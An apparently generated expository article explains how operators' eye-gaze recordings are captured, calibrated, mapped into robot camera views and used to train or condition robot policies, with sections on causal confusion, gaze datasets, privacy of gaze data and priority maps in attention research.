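# Using a human operator's attention and priorities to guide an agent's policy

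## Why an operator's attention matters to an agent

People who control, teach or supervise an artificial agent reveal, beyond their commands, what they look at and which outcomes they care about more. Researchers in robotics and machine learning record these signals, mostly with eye trackers, and use them to change what the agent does.

Suppose a remote operator guides a robot arm at a table that holds two identical cups and, near the edge, a bottle. ("Operator" here means anyone who controls, teaches or supervises the agent.) She watches through the robot's camera and steers the gripper to the left cup, swinging wide of the bottle on the way. A computer records the camera images and the arm's curved path, but not her reasons. She may have curved the path to avoid the bottle, because the arm's joints move more freely that way, or out of habit. She may have chosen the left cup because it is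 hers or because it was closer. An engineer who trains a robot on this recording has to settle both questions, and the answers matter once someone moves the bottle.

An eye tracker would have shown that she looked at the cup during the reach and glanced at the bottle more than once, which makes it less likely that her reach curved only out of habit. But she looked at the cup because she wanted it and at the bottle because she feared it would fall, and the eye tracker would have recorded only where she looked and when. Gaze is therefore more useful for finding which features of the scene led to her action than for finding which outcomes she cared about.

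### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes, and it is now usually a neural network. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as π(s, a), the probability of choosing action a in state s, where the state is the information about the environment that is relevant to the decision. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ through action a. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For the table, an engineer might give 1 point for the left cup in the gripper and subtract 10 for the bottle on the floor. Those numbers would express the operator's priorities, but she can do the job without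 working them out.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations instead, in the form of states paired with the actions that the demonstrator took in them. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from what was visible at the time. With N pairs of an observation o and an action a, training minimises

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a longer way round. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions score best, and then trains a policy on that function.

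Both methods normally learn only from the pairs. Zhang, Saran and colleagues (2020) point out in their review of the field, *Human Gaze Assisted Artificial Intelligence*, that such pairs leave the demonstrator's intent ambiguous. Their example is a driver who slows down because a pedestrian has appeared. The stored pair contains the street scene and the slowing car, but it doesn't indicate that the driver slowed for the pedestrian rather than for the parked cars or shop fronts.

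### The car that brakes when its brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) contains the standard illustration of what can go wrong. Two neural networks of the same design learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and Model B receives the same image without the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the light and braking nearly always occur together in the demonstrations. Model A learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until something presses the brake. Model B has less information, but because it cannot see the light, it learns to brake for pedestrians.

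Causal confusion is the name for this: a policy's reliance on something that went along with the right action in the demonstrations but did not cause it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the example in probabilities. In the recorded data P(brake | light on) is close to 1 and P(brake | light off) is close to 0. But if somebody switches the light on by hand, the driver brakes no more often than before:

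P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), which is far below 1.

The symbol "do" marks a variable that someone sets from outside rather than just observes. Behavioural cloning fits the observed probability, but safe driving depends on the probability with "do" in it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the brake and the light are connected because the hazard on the road causes both.

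Testing on held-back demonstrations does not catch the error, because they contain the same coincidence. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The policy trained on those screens predicted held-back demonstrations better than a policy trained on the plain game, but scored worse when it played. They also reprint driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that also received the car's past path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989), but managed little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often. The distance is the better evidence, because the collision counts vary so widely.

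The same problem can arise at the table. If the bottle happened to stand to the right of the chosen cup in every demonstration, a cloned policy could pass every test by choosing whichever cup is left of the bottle.

One remedy is to test which features of the scene cause the expert's action. Each of n features either is or is not a cause, which gives 2ⁿ possible explanations. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these explanations, then narrow them down by asking the expert what to do in states where the explanations disagree, or by letting the policy act and comparing the rewards. The first method needs an expert on call, and the second risks mistakes, such as a robot knocking over bottles. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) object that questioning the expert at every moment is prohibitively expensive. This objection is a little unfair to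 de Haan and colleagues, who ask only about the disputed states, but even those questions interrupt the expert. Banayeeanzade and colleagues propose using gaze instead, because a driver who brakes for a red traffic light tends to look at the light and not at the dashboard. In their tests on Atari games and simulated driving, policies that learned with gaze did better than plain behavioural cloning. Their mathematical argument assumes that the expert never looks at misleading features, which they concede does not always hold.

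The outcomes that matter to a person are no easier to infer. One could show the operator pairs of runs and ask which she prefers. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments that learned reward functions this way on three robot tasks, and causal confusion appeared there too, even with large numbers of comparisons. If the runs in which the bottle survived were also the slow ones, a reward function that favours slowness fits her answers as well as one that favours keeping the bottle intact.

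### Attention, goal and priority

Attention is the selection of part of a scene for further processing. It is overt when a person looks at what they are attending to and covert when they attend to something without looking at it. An eye tracker follows only overt attention. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz investigated covert attention in a darkened room, where he could keep his eyes fixed on a pinhole of light and still attend to a region elsewhere.

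A goal is what the operator is trying to achieve now, such as picking up the left cup. A priority is how much one object, goal or outcome matters to her compared with others. Goals change within seconds. Once the cup is in the gripper, her goal may be to set it on a tray. Her concern for the bottle lasts as long as it stands near the edge. Keeping the bottle safe may well matter more to her than picking up the cup, since breaking it would be irreversible, while she could retry a missed grasp.

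The cup has her attention and is her goal. The bottle has her attention and a high priority, but reaching it is not part of her goal. She may look at the other cup while she decides, after which it no longer has her attention, a priority or a place in her goal. Something flickering at the back of the room would catch her eye but be irrelevant to her task. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* describes how contrast and motion attract attention without any effort by the viewer.

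Mixing these up has practical consequences. If a robot treats every look as a choice of target, it will eventually reach for the bottle. If it treats only the grasped object as important, it will miss the warning in her glances at the bottle. If it measures importance by time spent looking, it will rate the bottle lower once she is satisfied that it is stable, although she would mind its fall just as much. *Gaze when walking to grasp an object in the presence of obstacles* (Voudouris and Brenner, 2025) gives some support for caution here. It found that people nearing a table looked mainly at the object they meant to grasp and at the obstacle beside it.

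### From a look to an action

Turning an operator's gaze into robot movement takes four steps. A device records where she looks. Software then maps that point into the agent's view, because the operator's view and the policy's input often come from different cameras. Next, a person or program interprets the look as a choice, a worry, a check on progress or a distraction. Finally, the system uses the interpreted signal to change the policy or its behaviour. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If the software maps her gaze to the right-hand cup when she was looking at the left-hand one, the gripper will go to the wrong cup even if the next step correctly interprets her look as a choice.

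The signal can enter at five points, and they differ in what they ask of the operator and in what an error costs.

An operator's gaze can be an input to the agent's policy. Engineers convert the gaze into a gaze map, a grid over the camera image whose values measure how much the operator looked at each part. They then add the map to the image as an extra layer, or multiply the image by it to dim the parts the operator didn't look at. Zhang, Saran and colleagues list both methods among the common uses of gaze. With either method, the policy needs a gaze map whenever it acts, either from a live person or from a second network that predicts where a person would look.

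Gaze can instead shape a training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Attention regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards the policy for attending where the operator looked. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After training, the robot works without an eye tracker. The method also needs little interpretation of the operator's gaze, because it treats whatever she looked at as relevant to the action, which is true of both the cup and the bottle.

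An operator's gaze can serve as a live instruction that supplies information missing from her words. "Pick up the cup" does not specify which of two identical cups she means, so in *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) let her indicate the cup by looking at it. This is gaze conditioning, in which the policy receives her current gaze as an input while it acts. If she looks at the wrong cup, the mistake has an immediate effect because the robot picks up that cup.

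The agent can also treat the operator's gaze as evidence about her goal, weighing it with her commands instead of simply obeying it. According to *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022), Huang and colleagues predicted what users were about to request with 76% accuracy from gaze alone. Roughly one guess in four was therefore wrong, which is too many for a robot that acts on each guess, but perhaps acceptable for one that only starts moving towards a cup. Such predictions are useful in shared autonomy, which combines the operator's commands with the agent's own actions, using a rule called arbitration to decide how much control each has.

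Finally, gaze can become part of a reward. Zhang, Saran and colleagues reason that people look at things related to the reward they want, so a good account of someone's reward function should explain her gaze as well as her actions. This is the most ambitious use of gaze and probably the easiest to get wrong. If the reward simply grew as the gripper neared whatever the operator looked at, the policy would learn to move the arm to the bottle every time.

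### Why supervision needs cheap signals

Limited human supervision is a wider problem in training and overseeing AI systems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, the work of making AI systems behave as people prefer. They count limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), supervision also becomes expensive and inconsistent as AI outputs grow longer and more complex.

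Gaze is attractive because the operator already produces it while working. She has to look at the table to steer the arm, and a tracker can record where she looks alongside her actions or, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues suggest, while she gives other kinds of feedback. This takes no extra effort from her, but somebody still has to buy the tracker, calibrate it and synchronize its clock with the robot's. Her gaze also can't be added to a recording afterwards. Pani and colleagues observe that the large robot datasets contain what the operator did but not where she looked. Two of these, RT-1 and DROID, hold 130,000 and 76,000 demonstrations, while Pani and colleagues' own dataset, which includes gaze, holds 12,000.

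### Where the idea comes from

The study of eye movements began with reading. Most histories credit the French ophthalmologist Louis Émile Javal, who in 1879 described how a reader's eyes jump along the line and pause, though *Eye-Tracking Research* advises some caution about this account. The pauses are now called fixations and the jumps saccades. In the middle of the twentieth century, Alfred Yarbus showed that where people look depends on their task. He gave one participant seven tasks with the same picture, for three minutes each, and the pattern of fixations changed with the task. DeAngelus and Pelz later repeated the experiment with 17 observers, as *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* reports. *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* calls the reverse question, whether one can infer the task from the eye movements, the inverse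 Yarbus problem. A robot faces a version of this problem when it uses an operator's gaze to work out which cup they want. Dana Ballard, Jeff Pelz, Mary Hayhoe, Michael Land and their colleagues then used eye tracking to study everyday manual work, recording people as they copied patterns of blocks, made sandwiches and made tea. Ballard and Hayhoe also co-wrote the 2020 review, which covers work with gaze in computer vision, language, decision-making and robotics. The review gives better and cheaper eye tracking, by then possible even with a webcam, as a main reason these applications appeared.

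## Recording gaze and placing it in the agent's view

The operator looks at the left cup in the robot's camera image, which is shown on a monitor. Before a policy can use her gaze, software has to turn it into a point on the screen, spread the point into a gaze map, and convert the map to the grid of image squares the policy uses. If the robot has other cameras, the software also has to locate the cup in their images. Any of these steps can shift the gaze location by a centimetre or two, which matters when a bottle stands next to the cup.

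### Trackers on the monitor and on the head

Most eye trackers work from two features of the eye, the centre of the pupil and the reflection of a light on the cornea. *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* (Alecka, Serpa and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for the Tobii Pro Fusion, a tracker used at a monitor, which shines near-infrared light at the eye and finds both features with its cameras. The pupil and reflection shift together when the operator moves her head slightly, but the pupil shifts relative to the reflection when she turns her eyes. The distance and direction from the reflection to the pupil therefore depend on where she is looking and hardly at all on small head movements.

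A screen tracker suits a remote operator because the monitor shows the robot's camera image, so the operator's gaze point on the monitor can be rescaled to a point in that image. Pani and colleagues recorded gaze for GazeAct this way, using a Tobii Pro Spectrum at 300 samples a second. For GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues mounted a GP3 HD tracker under a 23.8-inch monitor, with the player 65 cm away.

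An operator who stands beside the robot needs a wearable eye tracker. *Distribution of Globe Excursions Within the Orbits Monitored by Eye Tracking Glasses* describes the Tobii Pro Glasses 3, which have eight infrared lights and two cameras in each lens. Another camera on the bridge of the nose films the scene, and software marks the wearer's gaze point on that film. The Neon glasses from Pupil Labs instead use a neural network to estimate gaze directly from video of the eyes. Zuo and colleagues chose Meta's Aria glasses for Gaze2Act. According to *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025), these are less accurate than professional trackers, which can cost €20,000 and are much harder to carry. All such glasses report gaze relative to the wearer's view, which changes whenever she turns her head.

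### Calibration and error

Eyes differ from person to person, so the operator first calibrates the tracker by looking at points in known positions. The Neon glasses need one point, while Pani and colleagues used five for each participant and recalibrated each day. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020) recorded people playing Atari games and calibrated with sixteen points before every trial.

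A simple calibration corrects the measured horizontal angle h and vertical angle v with two equations:

h′ = a₁h + b₁v + c₁

v′ = a₂h + b₂v + c₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ shift every gaze point by the same amount, a₁ and b₂ scale the horizontal and vertical angles, and b₁ and a₂ correct for any mixing between the two. The software picks the six values that bring the corrected angles closest to the known points. Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, applied this correction to data already recorded from three virtual reality headsets. The worst headset remained the worst after correction, so poor initial calibration was not its only problem.

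Accuracy is the angle between the point a person looks at and the point the tracker reports. Precision is how tightly the reported points cluster while the eye rests. Manufacturers publish flattering figures for both. *Eye tracker calibration* plots manufacturers' accuracy figures for 15 trackers, which range from 0.3 to 0.75 degrees, and warns that a laboratory may not reach them. It also quotes an old estimate by Crane and Steele that trackers of this type cannot be more accurate than half a degree, because the pupil is not a stable reference. Tobii gives a median accuracy of 0.43 degrees for the Spectrum when the head is free to move. Tobii's *Compare our eye trackers* lists an accuracy of 0.3 degrees for the Fusion, but Alecka and colleagues measured 1.23 degrees when they tested it on 46 people with their heads on a chin rest.

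The table gives average errors that researchers themselves measured. The last column converts each angle into a distance on a surface one metre from the eyes.

| Tracker | Type | Average error | Error at 1 m | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink 1000 | At a monitor | 0.40° | 0.7 cm | Zhang, Walshe and colleagues |
| Meta Quest Pro | Headset | 1.04° | 1.8 cm | Chernysh and colleagues |
| Tobii Pro Fusion | At a monitor | 1.23° | 2.1 cm | Alecka and colleagues |
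| Pupil Labs Neon | Glasses | 1.41° | 2.5 cm | Alecka and colleagues |
| HTC VIVE Pro Eye | Headset | 1.50° | 2.6 cm | Chernysh and colleagues |
| HTC VIVE Focus Vision | Headset | 2.41° | 4.2 cm | Chernysh and colleagues |

The tests used different people and tasks, so small differences between rows from different teams mean little. The ranking can change even within one test. The Neon glasses were more accurate than the Fusion on a white background (1.20 against 1.35 degrees) but clearly less accurate on a black one (1.63 against 1.10).

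Most of these average errors are small enough to distinguish two cups standing 10 cm apart, but the largest errors are not. For each participant, Chernysh and colleagues calculated the error exceeded in only 5% of looks. Among the 5% of participants with the worst results, this figure reached 6.71 degrees on the Quest Pro and 8.37 on the Focus Vision, or about 12 and 15 cm at one metre. With 30 participants, these values come from only one or two people, but a company that hires operators will meet such people too. For them, a look at the left cup would sometimes register on the right one.

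Accuracy also tends to get worse during a session, which *A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery* (2019) calls drift. Chernysh and colleagues repeated their test later in the session and found that the error of the VIVE Pro Eye had risen by 0.70 degrees, but they had also darkened the background by then, which may explain the increase. Movement may also reduce accuracy. *Evaluating the Tobii Pro Glasses 2 and 3* reviews older studies that found no large difference between sitting, standing and walking, and a recent one that found a clear loss of accuracy from standing to walking, skipping and jumping. This is less of a concern for a seated operator. The simplest protection against drift is to recalibrate often, which partly explains the EyeLink's error of 0.40 degrees. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues limited most trials to 15 minutes and measured the error at the end of each one, after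 any drift had occurred.

Some failures do not appear in an average. The Quest Pro sometimes stopped delivering new samples, once for 6.04 seconds. When participants closed their eyes on instruction, it marked every sample as valid while the reported gaze wandered by 9.74 degrees, which would be 17 cm at the table. Any system that acts on live gaze needs its own check for closed eyes and repeated timestamps.

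### Deciding which samples count as looking

Some of the tracker's points fall between objects because the eyes were jumping from one to the other. A velocity filter removes these. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, used one at Amazon for operators who picked items from a container by remote control. Their software divides the angle between consecutive samples by the time between them. If this speed stays below 30 degrees a second for at least 100 milliseconds, the software keeps the samples as a fixation.

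The rule discards all other gaze points. Most of these come from saccades, and Genua and colleagues argue that they carry no information about what the operator wants because the brain suppresses vision during a saccade. But the rule also discards any steady look shorter than 100 milliseconds, and it can discard points recorded while the operator is watching a fast-moving object. For example, her eyes may well move faster than 30 degrees a second as she follows the toppling bottle.

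The filter also depends on the tracker's speed and noise. At 300 samples a second, the limit of 30 degrees a second allows a movement of only 0.1 degrees between samples. Tobii reports raw scatter of 0.08 degrees for the Spectrum in optimal conditions with the head free. This scatter alone would push some samples of a steady look over the limit, so data from a fast tracker needs smoothing before filtering.

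Pani and colleagues keep the full gaze stream to include brief fixations and quick shifts around a grasp, and average the gaze over a short window to suppress jitter. This seems reasonable for a training signal, since a few stray points barely affect a map built from many. Stray points matter more for Genua and colleagues, who had to decide within seconds which item the operator was after.

Each gaze sample also has to be matched to the right camera image. Pani and colleagues send an electrical pulse to the eye tracker and the robot's computer at the start and end of every demonstration, and synchronise the two clocks. Their software then assigns each gaze sample to the nearest camera frame. This aligns the recordings but can't remove the operator's reaction time, which is around 250 to 300 milliseconds. In an example from Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, a player of the game Breakout moves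 the paddle 287 milliseconds too late, or 17 frames at 60 frames a second. A policy trained on that recording would learn to move at the wrong moment. The researchers solved this by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Physical events such as a bottle falling can't be paused, so a robot operator's actions will always lag somewhat behind the images that prompted them.

### Building the gaze map

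A single pixel is a poor description of a look. The tracker may be off by a degree, and a person sees sharply over a small region around the point of gaze. Researchers therefore replace the point with a Gaussian, a round hill that is highest at the gaze point (x₀, y₀) and falls away smoothly:

H(x, y) = exp(−((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / 2σ²)

The spread σ sets the width of the hill. The value drops to 0.61 at a distance σ from the centre and to 0.14 at 2σ. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues set σ to one degree of visual angle on a screen 44.6 degrees wide.

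One gaze point per frame still leaves out much of what the operator knows. She may have checked the bottle a moment ago and still have its position in mind. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore add up Gaussians from neighbouring frames. For frame i the sum is

ḡᵢ = Σ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), with j running from −k to k.

Here N is a Gaussian centred on the gaze point of the frame j steps away, γ is its spread in the present frame, and I means it spreads equally in all directions. Because α and β are both below 1, the weight α^|j| shrinks and the spread γ/β^|j| grows with distance in time. The last step rescales the map so its values run from 0 to 1.

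The Atari experiments used α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. The current gaze point has a weight of 1, a point one frame away 0.7, and a point two frames away 0.7² = 0.49. The hills widen only slightly, from 15 to about 15.3 over two frames. The driving experiments used α = 0.8 and γ = 30, which gives distant frames more weight and makes every hill broader.

Suppose k is 2 and the operator looked at the cup in the first four of the five frames and at the bottle in the last. The cup gets 0.49 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.7 = 2.89, and the bottle gets 0.49, about a sixth as much. The sum handles saccades without a velocity filter because a point that the eyes crossed in one frame stays faint beside one where they rested. A short, worried glance at the bottle also stays faint.

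The sum includes future frames because the eyes tend to reach an object shortly before it becomes important. Future frames are available only in recordings, so a robot that uses the operator's gaze while it acts has to build its map from present and past frames.

Many current policies do not process an image pixel by pixel. They cut it into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. To compare gaze with the policy's own attention, Pani and colleagues add up the gaze map within each patch p and divide by the total over the image:

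Gₚ = (1/Z) Σ H(x, y), summed over the pixels in p, where Z is the sum of H over all pixels.

If four patches hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of gaze, their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The shares always sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, and a glance at the bottle lowers the cup's share. GABRIL fixes only the highest value, at 1, so the cup and the bottle can both score close to 1 if the operator looks at them equally. This works better for a scene with several things to watch.

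### Carrying a look from one camera to another

GazeAct's robot has a fixed camera above the table and one on each wrist. The operator watches one view at a time and switches between them, but the policy receives all three. If she looks at a cup in the top view, her gaze point therefore has to be placed on the cup in both wrist views too.

Before recording, Pani and colleagues photograph a chessboard with each camera to establish its optical properties and its position relative to the robot. The transfer then follows ordinary camera geometry. If she looks at pixel (u, v), and the surface there is at depth d, the software places the point in space at

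X = d · K⁻¹(u, v, 1),

where K holds the first camera's focal length and image centre. Next it converts X to the second camera's position and orientation and projects it into that camera's image. The result is only a candidate, because an error in the depth reading or in the wrist's position will shift it. A program called LightGlue then compares small visual details in the two images, but only within a limited region around the candidate, and reliable matches pull the point to a better place.

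To test this, an annotator marked the correct location by hand in 300 pairs of images. Geometry alone missed by 2.57 patches on average and the combined method by 1.36. If an image 16 patches wide showed 80 cm of table, these errors would be about 13 cm and 7 cm. For two cups 10 cm apart, the first error is larger than the gap between them and the second is more than half of it. The correction is well worth having, but the transferred gaze is still considerably less exact than the tracker that recorded it.

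Over five tasks, the transfer also failed for 29.0% of targets in the right wrist view and 20.6% in the left, because something blocked the view, the depth was missing, or the two images overlapped too little. In these cases the software falls back on a centre prior, which assumes that she looked near the middle of the image. That may be a fair guess when the wrist camera points at the object in the gripper, but it would usually be wrong for the bottle at the edge of the table. Pani and colleagues kept the original gaze and all the images, so a better method could redo the transfer later without new demonstrations.

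Geometry is no help when the operator wears glasses, unless something keeps track of her head. Zuo and colleagues match by appearance instead, and their method needs no camera calibration. When the operator says a keyword, a segmentation program called SAM3 outlines the object under her gaze in the image from her glasses. It also outlines every object it finds in the robot's image. A vision network, DINOv3, describes each patch of both images with a list of numbers, its features, and the software averages these over each outlined object. It then calculates the cosine similarity between her object's average f and each candidate's average fₖ,

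cos(f, fₖ) = f · fₖ / (|f| |fₖ|),

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and lower the more they differ. The candidate with the highest similarity becomes the target.

A second round of matching finds the part of the object the operator looked at. The software averages the features in a small square around her gaze point, for example on the handle of a hammer, and finds the most similar point in the robot's image. It searches only within the object it has already chosen, so it can't pick a similar handle elsewhere. The map is a Gaussian around this point, cut off at the outline of the object. Once the robot's hand covers the point, the software drops the Gaussian and keeps the outline. The operator can look elsewhere because the system tracks the object until she says the keyword again.

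The two cups in the example look the same, so they are hard to tell apart by appearance. Their averaged features would be nearly equal, and the choice might depend on lighting or on traces of the surroundings in the features. The cups that Zuo and colleagues used for training looked alike but had different patterns, one blue and one pink, and the competing methods received instructions that named the pattern. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that the matching works for similar objects, but weaker evidence that it works for identical ones. GazeAct relies instead on the cup's position, which differs even between identical cups. Zuo and colleagues report errors only for the robot's final choice, not for the matching alone. They expect trouble when objects hide one another, when the head moves fast, or when the operator's view differs greatly from the robot's.

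### Maps of pixels and lists of objects

Genua and colleagues do without a gaze map. Their system has a list of six possible items and calculates how probable the recorded gaze would be if each were the one the operator wanted, using a Gaussian around each item. Say her gaze point lands 2 cm from the left cup and 8 cm from the right one. With a spread σ of 3 cm, the left cup is favoured by

exp((8² − 2²) / (2 · 3²)) ≈ 28 to 1.

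If the tracker is poor and an engineer widens σ to 5 cm to allow for it, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. The list therefore accounts for tracker error in a way that is easy to see, and a robot choosing between a few known objects can use the numbers directly.

But a list that names only the things the robot might pick up will omit the bottle, and the operator's glances at the bottle will slightly favour whichever cup is closer to it. A list also doesn't show that she looked at the handle of the cup, or at the bare patch of table where she means to set it down. A pixel map keeps all of this and requires no object detector, but the policy has to interpret it. When the bottle partly covers the cup in the image, for example, gaze spread over both does not indicate which she meant. Gaze2Act combines an outlined object with a point inside it, which seems a sensible compromise for a robot that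 has to grasp things, although it depends on the outline being right.

### The main datasets

Two robot datasets in the table below, HARMONIC and DAA, come from a comparison by Pani and colleagues. The hours for the robot datasets are the number of demonstrations multiplied by their average length.

| Dataset | What people did | Amount | Gaze recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-HEAD | 20 Atari games | 117 hours | At a monitor, 1,000 samples a second |
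| GABRIL, Atari | 15 Atari games | 1,160 minutes | At a monitor |
| GABRIL, driving | 10 tasks in a driving simulator | 200 demonstrations, 71 minutes | At a monitor |
| HARMONIC | Assisted eating with a robot arm | 480 demonstrations, about 5 hours | Head-worn, 120 samples a second |
| DAA | 11 robot tasks | 224,210 demonstrations, about 150 hours | Head-worn, 120 samples a second |
| GazeAct | 40 robot tasks | 12,000 demonstrations, about 100 hours | At a monitor, 300 samples a second |

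*Atari-HEAD* has by far the densest record, with 328 million usable gaze samples and nearly 8 million actions, but it comes from only four amateur players. Because the game paused until they acted, they equalled or beat the recognised world record in eight of the games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected their own data because policies cloned from *Atari-HEAD* played badly in preliminary tests. They suspect that the players were not good enough. This is a little surprising given their scores, and the cause could instead be the stop-and-go play or the differences between the four players. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues advise users to divide the recordings into training and test sets before shuffling the frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and shuffling first would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

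GABRIL's recordings are smaller and cleaner. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told their players to look only at the monitor and discarded any episode in which someone was distracted or performed poorly. All the remaining driving demonstrations reach the end of the route without a collision. Gaze recorded from an operator during a working day would be messier, so a method that succeeds on these recordings still needs to be tested under those conditions.

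For GazeAct, 20 participants each performed every task 15 times, giving 300 demonstrations per task. The tasks come from homes, hospitals, kitchens, laboratories and sports, and last about 30 seconds each. DAA has far more demonstrations, but they average 2.4 seconds, which is long enough for little more than a reach. HARMONIC contains longer episodes of a single task. Its gaze points refer to the view of the person wearing the tracker, so anyone who wants to train a robot on them must first transfer them to the robot's view.

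### What a gaze recording discloses

A gaze recording reveals more than which cup an operator looked at, and she may not realize this when she agrees to it. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of nurses who operated infusion pumps, lists saccade rate, blink rate and fixation length as indicators of workload. An employer who collects gaze data to train a robot could therefore also use it to judge how hard each operator finds the job. The glasses in that study had a microphone and filmed everything in front of the wearer, so they could also record colleagues who had not consented.

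Some of the information is medical. Alecka and colleagues write that eye recordings help diagnose neurological disorders and that the way a person fixates is a biomarker of eye health and cognitive processes. They also mention that some trackers analyse the texture of the iris to measure how the eye rolls. Iris texture can identify a person, so raw video of the eyes is more sensitive than the gaze points that software extracts from it. Neon recordings go to the manufacturer's online platform for storage and processing, so the manufacturer holds the data too. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues value gaze because it carries information about a person's motives and the rewards they expect, which few people would knowingly hand over with a recording of their work.

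A developer could limit what the data reveals about the operator by storing only the finished gaze maps. A map averaged over several frames and pooled into patches no longer contains blinks or the speed of saccades, though it still shows what held the operator's attention. But without the raw gaze, nobody could repair the data later. Pani and colleagues can improve their transfer between cameras only because they kept the raw gaze, at 300 samples a second, for all 20 participants.

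## What looking reveals about priorities and what it misses

A correctly placed gaze map shows that the operator looked at the bottle, but not why. To find out why people look where they do, researchers have filmed them making tea, tracked their eyes as they chose snacks, and recorded brain activity in monkeys searching a screen. Their findings indicate that gaze is a good guide to what matters for the current task, but a poor guide to how much the person values each object.

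### Saliency maps and priority maps

Some things attract the eye whatever the viewer is doing. *Computational modelling of visual attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) gives the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, and describes how a computer program can predict such effects from the image alone. The program first makes separate maps for features such as colour, brightness and orientation. Within each map it compares every spot with its surroundings, because a red jacket stands out among black ones but not among other red ones. It then combines the maps into a saliency map, which scores how conspicuous each place is. Attention goes to the place with the highest score. The program then suppresses that place for a while (inhibition of return) so that attention can move to the next highest.

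In its basic form, this map would be the same for every operator. A bottle with a bright red cap would score highly whether or not the operator cared about it.

A priority map also includes what the viewer is trying to do. Fecteau and Munoz used the term in 2006, and *Attention, Intention, and Priority in the Parietal Lobe* (Bisley and Goldberg) applies it to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey brain. *The neural instantiation of a priority map* (Bisley and Mirpour, 2019) illustrates the idea with a person searching for a circle among other shapes. A yellow triangle that stands out produces a slightly higher peak on the map than its neighbours, and the circle produces a much higher one.

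The evidence comes from single neurons, each of which responds to one part of the visual field. In experiments that Bisley and Goldberg review, eight objects stayed on a screen while a monkey moved its eyes and so brought one of them into a neuron's part of the field. The neuron responded weakly if the object had been there all along and did not matter to the task. It responded strongly if the object had just flashed on, or if the monkey knew it would have to look at that object next.

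When a search display appears, the neurons respond equally to the target and to other objects for about 70 milliseconds. After that, the response also depends on whether the object is the target and whether the monkey is about to look at it. These contributions come close to a simple sum:

response = visual signal + task signal + eye-movement signal

To get this fit, the researchers had to amplify the task signal for trials in which the monkey wasn't about to look at the object.

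"Priority" has a narrower meaning on a priority map than it has for the operator. On the map, it is how strongly a place competes for the next look, which can change several times a second. Her priority for the bottle is how much she would mind if it fell, and that stays the same when she looks away. In *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), even a group of 21 researchers who set out to agree on definitions found striking differences in how they themselves used the central terms of their field.

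### How tasks direct the eyes

Yarbus's seven instructions, described earlier, all concerned one painting, in which a man unexpectedly enters a family's living room. The viewer looked mostly at the people's faces when asked to estimate their ages, and more at the furniture and clothes when asked how wealthy the family was. The picture was the same each time, so its saliency map could not explain the difference. However, these results come from a single viewer who had nothing to do except look at the painting.

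Everyday tasks give stronger evidence. In 1999, Land, Mennie and Rusted filmed three people making tea while a head-mounted camera recorded where they looked. They very rarely looked at anything irrelevant. On average, their eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before their hands began to handle it, and moved to the next object 0.61 seconds before their hands had finished. The researchers could clearly identify the function of about a third of the looks, such as finding something for later, guiding the hand, bringing two objects together, or checking a water level. Hayhoe and her colleagues added irrelevant objects to a table where people made sandwiches. Roughly half of all looks landed on these objects before people started the task, and fewer than one in five did once they were working.

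Johansson, Westling and colleagues (2001), in *Eye–Hand Coordination in Object Manipulation*, studied a task close to the operator's. People picked up a bar, moved it, sometimes around an obstacle, to press a switch, and put it back. They always looked at the places where contact would occur: the part of the bar they would grip, the switch, and the surface where they would set the bar down. Their gaze reached each place before the hand or bar did and left at about the moment of contact. They never looked at their own hand or the moving bar. They looked at the obstacle on some trials but not others.

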